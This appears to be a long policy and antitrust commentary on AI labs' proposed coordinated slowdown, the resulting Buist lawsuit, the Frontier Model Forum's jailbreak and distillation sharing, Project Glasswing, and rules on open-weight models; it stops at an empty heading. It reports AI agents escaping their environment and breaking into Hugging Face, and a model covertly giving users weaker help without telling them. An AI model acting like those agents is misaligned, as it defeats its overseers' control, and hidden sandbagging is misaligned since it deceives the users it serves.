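On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatures that day, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, and the total later passed 1,200. The signatories wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to prepare for future coordination and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Under the *Noerr* decision, firms may lawfully make such a request to the government together.

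In August some of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means making an AI system act as its designers intend.

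Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and because a more capable group of agents that behaved like those in the Hugging Face incident could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do even if the other labs did not. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

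The second step raised the antitrust problem. Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated the labs' discussions "or at least" enabled them. The government would not have to take part, he wrote, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all publicly agreed with the proposals on the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman also welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said OpenAI did not need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting "the work of providing this confidence". Fortune does not date that remark, but Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) dates it to 14 September, two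 days after the essay, so Altman seems to have responded twice. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had started working together several weeks earlier, before Amodei publicly called for coordination.

### What the plaintiffs allege

Four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September, six days after the essay. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent every other paying subscriber in the country. The plaintiffs allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. They want triple damages, a court order against the alleged agreement and a jury trial.

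The plaintiffs argue that consumers are harmed when the main rivals agree that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce", because a subscription is worth less if the service improves more slowly. According to Stan, their evidence consists of executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs add that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency ordered the labs to act.

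The complaint does not allege that the safety concerns are false. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even warned that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. Leaving the labs' sincerity unchallenged is sensible, because sincerity is no defence if a court treats the alleged agreement as a restriction on output that is illegal per se. The plaintiffs also say that they don't object to the labs asking for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption, but that they do object to the labs going ahead without an exemption.

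The labs did not immediately respond when the Associated Press, which wrote the Fortune story, asked for comment on the suit. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on the merits.

### An agreement or a shared opinion?

Under the *Twombly* decision, the plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible. Competitors who say similar things at the same time may have reached the same conclusion separately. The labs had an obvious reason to do so, because the Hugging Face incident had alarmed the whole industry. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

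The plaintiffs have more than similar statements. One competitor proposed coordination in writing, three others approved within a day, and OpenAI then confirmed that some of them had been working together. Most plaintiffs who suspect a cartel start with less. The essay alone could not violate section 1, which requires at least two parties. The FTC can pursue an unaccepted invitation to collude under a different statute, but private plaintiffs can't, so the subscribers need to show that another lab accepted.

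It is much less clear what the other labs accepted. A chief executive who agrees with a rival about a danger has not promised to delay a release. When Altman supported a federal framework, he was supporting a law, and *Noerr* protects that kind of advocacy. "The work of providing this confidence" could mean setting joint limits or having each lab let outsiders check its systems.

In an essay that Felstead discussed in June, Anthropic's research institute said that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The public statements in September settled none of these points. A vaguer understanding could still be illegal, but a lab that wanted to honour it would not know how much to slow down, and its rivals would struggle to tell whether it had complied.

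Lehane's confirmation is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, but it doesn't show what the work involved. Engineers from three labs might have spent those weeks comparing ways to test models for hacking skills, which would usually be lawful. They might instead have discussed how long to wait before their next releases, which would be much riskier legally. Lehane named Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not SpaceXAI, so the case against SpaceXAI seems to depend more on Musk's public reply.

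Hetzscholdt (2026), in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*, published a commentary written by ChatGPT that says the complaint also alleges a working group dating from July. A chatbot's summary is weak support for that detail. If the group existed, its agendas and messages would be much better evidence than anything the executives posted online. The plaintiffs could demand them if the judge lets the case proceed.

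The complaint also treats Amodei's waiver request as proof that the labs knew coordination was legally risky, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof that they intended to coordinate anyway. The first inference is weak, because a careful company asks about the law before it acts. If courts treated such requests as confessions, companies would stop making them. Altman's refusal could plausibly mean either that OpenAI knew it needed permission and went ahead without it, or that it thought the work it had in mind was already legal.

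### What would the labs have held back?

"Pacing" in Amodei's essay can be read narrowly or broadly. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and to let outside evaluators confirm that they are safe. This resembles a minimum standard. A lab that finished its safety work sooner could release sooner, so the labs would still compete.

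But the essay also says that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". If the labs agreed on a rate of improvement and kept to it even after their models had passed every test, they would be restricting the main thing their customers pay for. The word "unchecked" in the second step favours the narrow interpretation, since it suggests that progress could continue once someone had checked it. But the labs never published a draft agreement, so that word doesn't settle the matter.

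It is unclear how broad a waiver the labs wanted. Amodei asked for a narrow one covering certain conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them carry out a coordinated slowdown. The narrow waiver might let engineers compare test results without a lawyer in the room, while the broad one would cover the slowdown itself. The labs could clear this up by publishing the text of their requests.

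Critics can also point to Amodei's statement that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Customers normally benefit when a company's commercial advantage is insecure, because the company has to keep improving its product to stay ahead. But any solution to the prisoner's dilemma must protect each lab from its rivals, even if every lab is sincere. One would therefore expect such a statement from either a would-be cartel or a lab that is afraid to be the only one to stop.

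Anthropic had a financial interest in whether a slowdown happened, but its finances don't show whether one would have made it richer. Karpf notes that the company was ahead of OpenAI, had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public, while telling investors that it could compete for more than $30 trillion in revenue. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would help preserve its lead, but it could also frighten investors who were paying for rapid growth.

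### Were subscribers harmed?

A court can find an agreement to restrict output illegal even if the firms never carry it out. But to collect damages, private plaintiffs must show that the agreement cost them something, which is hard in *Buist* because the suit was filed so early.

A subscriber who pays $20 a month would have paid about $4 for the six days between the essay and the lawsuit. If the alleged pact had already made the service 10 percent less valuable, that subscriber would have lost 40 cents, or $1.20 after tripling. With ten million such subscribers, the labs would owe $12 million. If the pact lasted a year, each subscriber would lose $24, and the labs would owe $720 million after tripling. The case could become serious for the labs if a slowdown happened and lasted, but the 10 percent figure is invented, and finding the true one would be very hard.

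To measure the subscribers' loss, an economist would have to estimate how quickly the models would have improved without the agreement. Subscribers also differ from buyers who paid an inflated price for a finished product, because subscribers got the service that existed when they paid. Their loss depends on improvements that they expected but that the labs may never have promised. The plaintiffs could more easily seek a court order, since they would need to show only a threat of harm.

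The labs showed little outward sign of slowing down in the weeks after the essay. On 29 September OpenAI announced a large set of new products, including a personal assistant (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). This is only weak evidence that the labs were still racing, since OpenAI must have started work on those products much earlier. A slowdown that began in September might not affect customers for months.

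### How officials reacted

Ferguson, the FTC chairman, responded three days after the essay. Besides calling for deep suspicion, he said that the labs were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", as Godoy reported. His concern about combining new rules with an exemption makes economic sense. If the leading labs agreed to slow down, customers could turn to developers outside the agreement, unless regulation kept those developers out. But Ferguson was describing a danger rather than reporting the result of an investigation. His argument is also weaker if the rules the labs want would not keep newcomers out.

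Others in the administration were also hostile. Law360's headline attributes the phrase "moat-digging" to the Trump administration. Fortune reported that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". None of these remarks is a legal finding against the labs.

Some officials were more open to the idea, which had some support in Congress before Amodei's essay made it famous. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year. The exemption had not become law when the subscribers sued, so the labs could not rely on it.

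The European Union's top competition official disagreed with the premise that competition makes AI more dangerous. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* also reports that a senior US official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Amodei writes in his essay that Anthropic has tried to get companies to compete on safety, so he too thinks that rivalry can reduce risk. He and the European official disagree about whether it still does so when every lab is hurrying to build a more capable system.

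On 29 September the White House got rivals OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI to sign a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu summarised it as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

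The accord contains some of the common safeguards that Amodei wanted but no agreed slowdown. Rivals can evidently endorse outside checks without also limiting one another's progress. They may not keep their word, because the obligation is only moral and carries no penalty.

### Why ask permission to slow down?

Sacks had raised the obvious objection by 14 September, asking why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). A lab doesn't need permission to slow down on its own. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident in August. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October after another escape, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has also let in outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals,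 though the rest of the essay turns to proposals for legislation.

Sacks is therefore right about the law, and OpenAI's pauses show that a lab can stop despite competition. But they don't show that a lab could stop for long without losing many customers. The August pause covered only part of OpenAI's work, and the company released a major model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. The second pause lasted less than two weeks, and OpenAI held its product launch during it. Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety research, and a company might lose most of its customers in two years even if it would lose very few in two weeks.

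A pause by one lab may also do little to slow the industry. If the leader is three months ahead of the next lab and stops work, the most advanced AI stops improving for about three months, until the second lab overtakes it. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the public deliberation it thinks is missing. This is a reasonable argument for coordination, but it also excuses the leader from making a sacrifice. A lab that wanted to prove its sincerity could announce a limited delay of its own and invite others to match it, with each free to refuse. Even that would carry some legal risk if the labs had privately arranged the responses.

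The labs need legal protection to make binding promises to one another. An assurance from the FTC would not be enough, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. Felstead warned in June that a lab's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation and triple damages. The *Buist* suit came less than three months later, before the labs had announced any joint limit. A statute could give much stronger protection than a regulator's promise, which helps explain why the companies went to Congress.

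Government can also slow the labs down without any agreement among them. Earlier in 2026, according to Fortune (2026), export controls forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. If officials were willing to set a pace for the whole industry, the labs would have much less need for a waiver.

In September the president was unwilling to regulate AI. A waiver is most useful to the labs in that situation, but a government that doesn't want to regulate may also be a poor supervisor of any deal they make. Hanley and Rao, two of the harshest critics, call the exemption request a ruse but still see a need for safety talks, and they propose a way to structure them until Washington has what they consider real leadership.

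## Can a safety group shut out the firms that are not in it?

The subscribers in *Buist* accuse the labs of going easy on one another. Cooperating labs could also hurt competition by keeping something useful from firms outside their group, but only if three conditions hold. The group must control something valuable, outsiders must be unable to get it elsewhere at a reasonable cost, and the members must compete with those outsiders. A club of airlines that shares accident reports does little harm if a new airline can read similar reports in a public database. If the club owns the country's only flight simulator and shuts out other airlines, the new airline may be unable to train its pilots.

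### The Frontier Model Forum

The AI industry's main safety group is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the news list in the Forum's *Publications*. The Forum's director named the same six members in testimony to Congress in June 2026 (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). The Forum's *Our mission* says that members' fees fund the Forum, that their representatives sit on its board, and that it does not lobby.

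The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires an applicant to show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The applicant must publicly acknowledge the risks of such models, publish guidelines for managing them, support safety research, and have a review process that could delay or stop a release. It must also take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

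The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months. A developer six months behind the leaders could therefore qualify. The criteria don't rule out publishing a model's weights, and Meta was one of the best-known suppliers of open models when it joined. An open-weight developer can delay a release as easily as any other developer, as long as the weights are not yet public.

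A small developer would find it much harder to join. The startup in the earlier example, with 20 employees and a $1.4 million model, would almost certainly fail the capability test. A startup with a $140 million model might pass, but it would have to commit money for three years to a body that its competitors oversee.

A company that stays out of the Frontier Model Forum mostly loses access to information. In March 2025 the Forum's members agreed to tell one another about flaws in their models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Only members receive this information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The flaws include jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. By February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and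 improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*.

Sharing jailbreaks could give members an advantage. If each of the six found 50 different jailbreaks a year and shared them all, every member would know 300, while an outsider that worked just as hard would know 50. The outsider would have to spend more to make its model equally safe, or accept a weaker product. Customers would also be less safe, since attackers can use the outsider's model too.

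Outsiders can get much of what the Frontier Model Forum knows without joining. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. It has also published a method for rating how dangerous a cyber jailbreak is, and anyone can comment on it until 21 December 2026, according to *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. In February the Forum said it planned to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, so small developers would be the last to benefit.

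Elon Musk's xAI is the best evidence that a lab can compete without joining the Frontier Model Forum. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes xAI as the only major frontier lab outside the Forum. But xAI is rich, so its experience is weaker evidence that a startup could do the same. For now, the Forum seems to offer its members a useful service that rivals can do without. Outsiders can't fully check this because, as the post *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out, the members have not published the whole sharing agreement.

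The Forum would matter far more if it gained legal power. Thomas wants Congress to make every developer above certain thresholds join, and to let the Forum suspend unsafe models under a federal agency's supervision. The Forum could no longer exclude a developer that met the thresholds. But each developer would have to obey rules its rivals had helped to write, and would need the Forum's permission to sell, which it could not get elsewhere. Thomas thinks compliance costs would not be much of a barrier to entry, because frontier models already cost billions of dollars. The estimates for SB 53 support that, but a suspension could cost a young company much more than compliance would.

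### Joint action against copying

In April 2026 the labs' cooperation extended to a problem more directly tied to their revenue. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that train models on their outputs.

In this kind of training, called distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. This can transfer much of the strong model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Labs often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Forum uses the term "adversarial distillation" for copying that is covert or usually breaks the original developer's terms.

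The labs have good reasons to defend themselves jointly. According to Maldonado in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had held 16 million exchanges with its Claude model. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which a heavy user might produce in a few weeks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Michigan Public (2026) that finding such traffic would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Chan thought labs could do better by sharing information, since a pattern one lab has learned to recognise may appear at another the next day.

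The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* also makes a safety argument, warning that a copy may acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that the danger grows when the copier releases the new model openly, because criminals can then use it with nothing to stop them. The US government has encouraged the labs' cooperation. In a memo of 23 April, the White House promised to promote wider information sharing among American developers, according to Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026).

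The same facts also fit a commercial explanation. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* described the labs as protecting their "commercial edge" from Chinese rivals that were eroding their pricing power. Other American companies benefit from those rivals. Michigan Public notes that Anysphere, the San Francisco maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its latest product on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If the labs' cooperation makes such models worse or more expensive, it will hurt businesses like Anysphere.

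The law does not clearly treat distillation as theft. Whizy Kim of the newsletter Tech Brew explains that AI outputs can't be copyrighted in the United States, so the labs have relied on their terms of service. LawAI, a legal research institute, also questions the common assumption that distillation is theft. A company that opens thousands of fake accounts is deceiving the labs whether or not the outputs are copyrighted, but a startup that pays for access under its own name and trains a small model on the answers may only have broken a contract.

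Cooperation can remove a copier's alternatives. A developer blocked only by Anthropic can turn to OpenAI or Google, but one blocked by all three loses three of the best sources of models to distil from. It could still distil from open models whose licences allow this, but it would probably get a weaker result.

It is harder to say whether customers lose overall. A lab that spends $1 billion on training may not recover the money if a copy sells for a tenth of the price a few months later. Blocking copies could therefore make AI more expensive today while giving labs more reason to build better models.

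Telling other labs how to recognise fake accounts is easy to defend, especially if each lab decides for itself whom to block. An agreement among labs to refuse service to a named competitor, or to write identical bans into their contracts, would look much more like a cartel. No public evidence shows that the labs have made such an agreement. Critics would learn a lot from knowing whether the labs ever share information about customers who used their real names. The Forum concedes that every method of adversarial distillation it describes also has harmless uses, so the labs' efforts could affect honest developers too.

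### Who got Claude Mythos first?

On 7 April 2026, the day after Bloomberg's report, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The project gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The 11 launch partners were Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security companies Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

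Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, or about $2 million each if some 50 organisations shared it equally. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. They were to use the model for defensive security work and, as far as they could, share what they learned with one another.

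Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, warned that this arrangement could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act. Google could use Mythos to repair its browser while smaller competitors waited. If Anthropic later released the model to everyone, attackers could use it against the unrepaired products, and Google's browser would look safer. CrowdStrike, which sells security services, would gain a similar advantage over smaller security firms. Singh also objected that no one had explained how Anthropic chose the members. Singh thought a court might treat the arrangement as a joint refusal to deal, which can be illegal per se.

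Anthropic had a strong safety reason to start with a small group. A model that finds software flaws so they can be repaired can also help criminals exploit them, and every new user is another person who might misuse it or let someone else in. Giving access first to the companies whose software runs on billions of devices protects a large part of the public while adding few users. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the early partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the start of June. That makes it hard to accept the claim, made by critics Singh mentions, that the danger was just marketing.

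The browser part of Singh's argument has weakened since. It depends on attackers getting Mythos's skills before the excluded companies do. In June, Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that pass cybersecurity requests to an older model. Some of Google's rivals also had help. Meserole's testimony cites a March 2026 post by Mozilla about improving the security of its Firefox browser with Anthropic's team of testers.

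The concern about small security firms is more serious, because finding flaws is the service they sell. A firm without Mythos could not offer its customers the same search as CrowdStrike, whatever attackers did. One alternative was a similar OpenAI programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed very well in British government tests published at the end of April. A firm that could get into the programme might have been behind for only a few weeks.

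In its announcement, Anthropic partly answered the charge of exclusivity in advance. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, donated $4 million to open-source security groups, and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over the work. In June it added about 150 organisations. On 6 October it opened a wider programme with three levels of access, and qualifying security teams can apply. An excluded firm may therefore have waited up to six months, which could have lost it a few contracts but probably didn't drive many firms out of business.

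It is also unclear who agreed to exclude whom. Singh treats Glasswing as obviously joint conduct. The partners' exchange of information is joint, but if Anthropic alone chose the members, leaving out a small security firm looks more like one supplier choosing its customers. Singh's case would be much stronger if CrowdStrike or Google had asked Anthropic to keep a competitor out, but there is no public evidence that either did.

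### When one lab turns away its rivals

The June release of Fable 5 started another dispute over exclusion, this time about a policy that Anthropic adopted alone. In the model's 319-page system card, which describes its abilities and safeguards, Anthropic disclosed that Fable would give deliberately weaker help with building frontier models, including designing AI chips and the systems that train large models. Users would not know when the restriction applied. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, according to the passage reproduced in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026).

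Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who co-wrote the 2025 paper on entity-based regulation, called Anthropic's covert limits "secret sabotage". Ball wrote that the move "massively and profoundly raises the status" of the argument that labs have hyped safety to justify monopolistic behaviour, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. His criticism concerns Anthropic's credibility more than whether it broke the law. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected more directly on competitive grounds, saying that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried to do the same.

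Anthropic apologised within about two days and made the restriction visible. Fable now passes such requests to an older Claude model and tells the user. The company said that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them for weaknesses, and that it had hidden this one to release the model quickly. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

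The restriction itself therefore survived. The revised text of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) justifies it by the danger of speeding up other developers "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". That fear is reasonable when a rival is careless, but the restriction depends on the subject of a request, so a careful rival is refused too. It also doesn't slow Anthropic's own research. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts that the motive may be partly competitive but considers it legitimate for a company to refuse to help its competitors.

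American law mostly takes the same view. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements, and a company acting alone can generally choose its customers. Section 2 covers single firms, but only those that have monopoly power, or are close to getting it, and use improper means to gain or keep it. A Section 2 case against Anthropic would be difficult because the company has several strong competitors. A developer that Anthropic turns away can try OpenAI or Google, and either may want the business. Courts also hesitate to make firms help their rivals, since a company has less reason to build something valuable if it must then share it.

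That reasoning fails if the other labs refuse as well. Bloomberg reported that distillation violates the terms of all three companies now sharing information about it. If each company wrote its ban independently, there is no agreement that could violate section 1, yet a developer that wants to train on the best models' answers has almost as few options as it would under a cartel.

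## Would limits on open-weight models shut out competition?

A startup that the closed labs turn away can still download an open-weight model, and so can a customer who thinks the labs charge too much. This alternative holds down the labs' prices even for people who never use an open model, so a rule that removed open models could be worth a great deal to the labs.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough chips can host the model and sell access to it. The hosts all sell the same product, so they compete mainly on price and speed. This pushes the price down towards the cost of running the model. Suppose a host charges $1 to summarise a thousand customer calls with an open model. A closed model makes fewer mistakes, which saves the customer $2 in staff time, so the closed lab can charge up to $3. If the next open model narrows the quality gap enough to cut that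 saving to $1, the lab can charge at most $2, even if no customer switches.

### How close and how cheap are open models?

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It matched the score the best closed model had reached 93 days earlier, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* The research group Epoch AI put the average lag in early 2026 at four months. The real lag may be longer, because public test questions can leak into training data. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones.

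Open models are also much cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares pairs of open and closed models on hacking tasks that both always solved, using the developers' advertised prices. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost 28 cents, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. The discount on general work seems smaller. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model in September scored three points below the best closed model on a general index and cost 60 percent as much.

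Mozilla has long promoted open software, but its usage figures come partly from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many competing models. In August, eight of the ten most used models there had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. People who use such a service like to compare models, so the figures probably overstate open models' share of the whole market.

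Large American companies use Chinese models too. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures don't reflect this competition.

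Some customers will still pay more for closed models. In expert-graded professional work, Anthropic's Fable 5 led Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer its work about 63 percent of the time. Mozilla's survey also found that developers get open models into production less often than closed ones. The most common difficulties were computing costs, security and maintenance.

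The pressure on prices may not last, because developers have trouble recovering training costs when anyone can host their models. In a report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November, the chairmen of two House committees say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. They warn that a cheap model can become expensive to depend on. But a customer who has already downloaded a model can generally keep running it, even if the developer raises its prices or stops publishing weights.

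### Why a neutral rule can hit open release harder

Lawmakers can disadvantage open models without mentioning them. A duty to monitor use has this effect, and so do three other common safety duties.

| Duty | Developer that keeps the weights | Developer that publishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a dangerous model | Switches off access | Can stop distributing it, but copies remain |
| Monitor use | Scans requests on its own servers | Sees only the requests it hosts itself |
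| Cut off a user | Closes the account | Can't stop someone who has a copy |
| Keep safeguards working | Updates them when someone gets around them | Can't stop users from removing them |

A law could put some of these duties on companies that host open models for others. A host can monitor requests and close accounts, so this would catch careless criminals, but a determined criminal could rent chips and run a private copy.

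A rule that requires developers to be able to withdraw a model or cut off a user is harder on those who publish their models, but it is not necessarily unfair. They can do neither after publication, which makes publishing a dangerous model riskier than selling access to it. The rule becomes suspect when it covers models that would do little harm in anyone's hands.

### What SB 1047 would have required

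SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows how much a rule's effect on open-weight developers depends on its wording. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". The first draft defined this as covering all copies and derivatives of the model, and open-source developers feared they would have to switch off copies on strangers' computers. The final text covered only copies that the developer controlled, so an open-weight developer could have met the requirement.

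The provisions on derivative models were a bigger obstacle. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies that others had fine-tuned with less than roughly $10 million of computing. A developer had to take reasonable care to prevent its model and the derivatives from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not release the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.

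Suppose a company spends $150 million on a model, trains it to refuse requests for help with attacking power grids, and publishes the weights. A criminal then spends $5,000 retraining it to remove the refusals. The altered copy is still a derivative of the company's model, so the company may have to show in court that it took reasonable care to prevent the attack that follows. A closed lab would have the same duty, but a criminal can't retrain a model without access to its weights. If another firm instead spent $12 million on fine-tuning the model and passed a separate computing threshold, it would be responsible as the developer of a new model.

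The bill did not require perfect safety. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere, and a company could safely have published a model that lacked dangerous abilities even with its safeguards removed. But a company with a more capable model would have had to guess what a court would consider reasonable, and the cautious choice would have been to keep the weights private.

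The bill would have had little immediate effect on competition. Meta's largest open model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with less than half the computing power that would have brought it under the bill, so the burden would have fallen on later models. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which California passed instead, omits both the shutdown duty and the duty to prevent harm from derivatives.

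SB 53 also illustrates Newsom's objection. The law's heavier duties begin at $500 million, and Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was better at hacking than any other open model AISI had tested.

### From large models to Chinese ones

Recent American proposals have often focused on where a model comes from. In its March 2025 suggestions to the White House for a national AI plan, OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled, and proposed that the countries closest to the United States ban Chinese models that violate privacy and create security risks. After press reports of a proposed ban, a spokesperson said that OpenAI did not want to restrict people's use of DeepSeek, and that it wanted to give more countries access to American computing power if their data centres avoided risky Chinese technology.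 Even this milder version could have discouraged those data centres from hosting a cheap competitor to OpenAI.

The issue returned in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. Officials considered security warnings, limits on government purchasing, and adding Chinese labs to the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) says that a listing would effectively block American access without a licence. But Z.ai is already on the list under its former name, Zhipu, and people can still download its weights. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that by mid-October the government had not listed any of the labs over distillation.

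Other measures have been milder. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that a plan for voluntary government review of advanced models would leave out cheaper open ones. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (Reuters, 2026) reports that officials were considering in November whether to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Such a rule would discourage use without forbidding it.

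The House chairmen went further in their November report, comparing Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). But they found that no American open model offered what customers wanted at a competitive price, and recommended building one.

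### Who would gain from restrictions?

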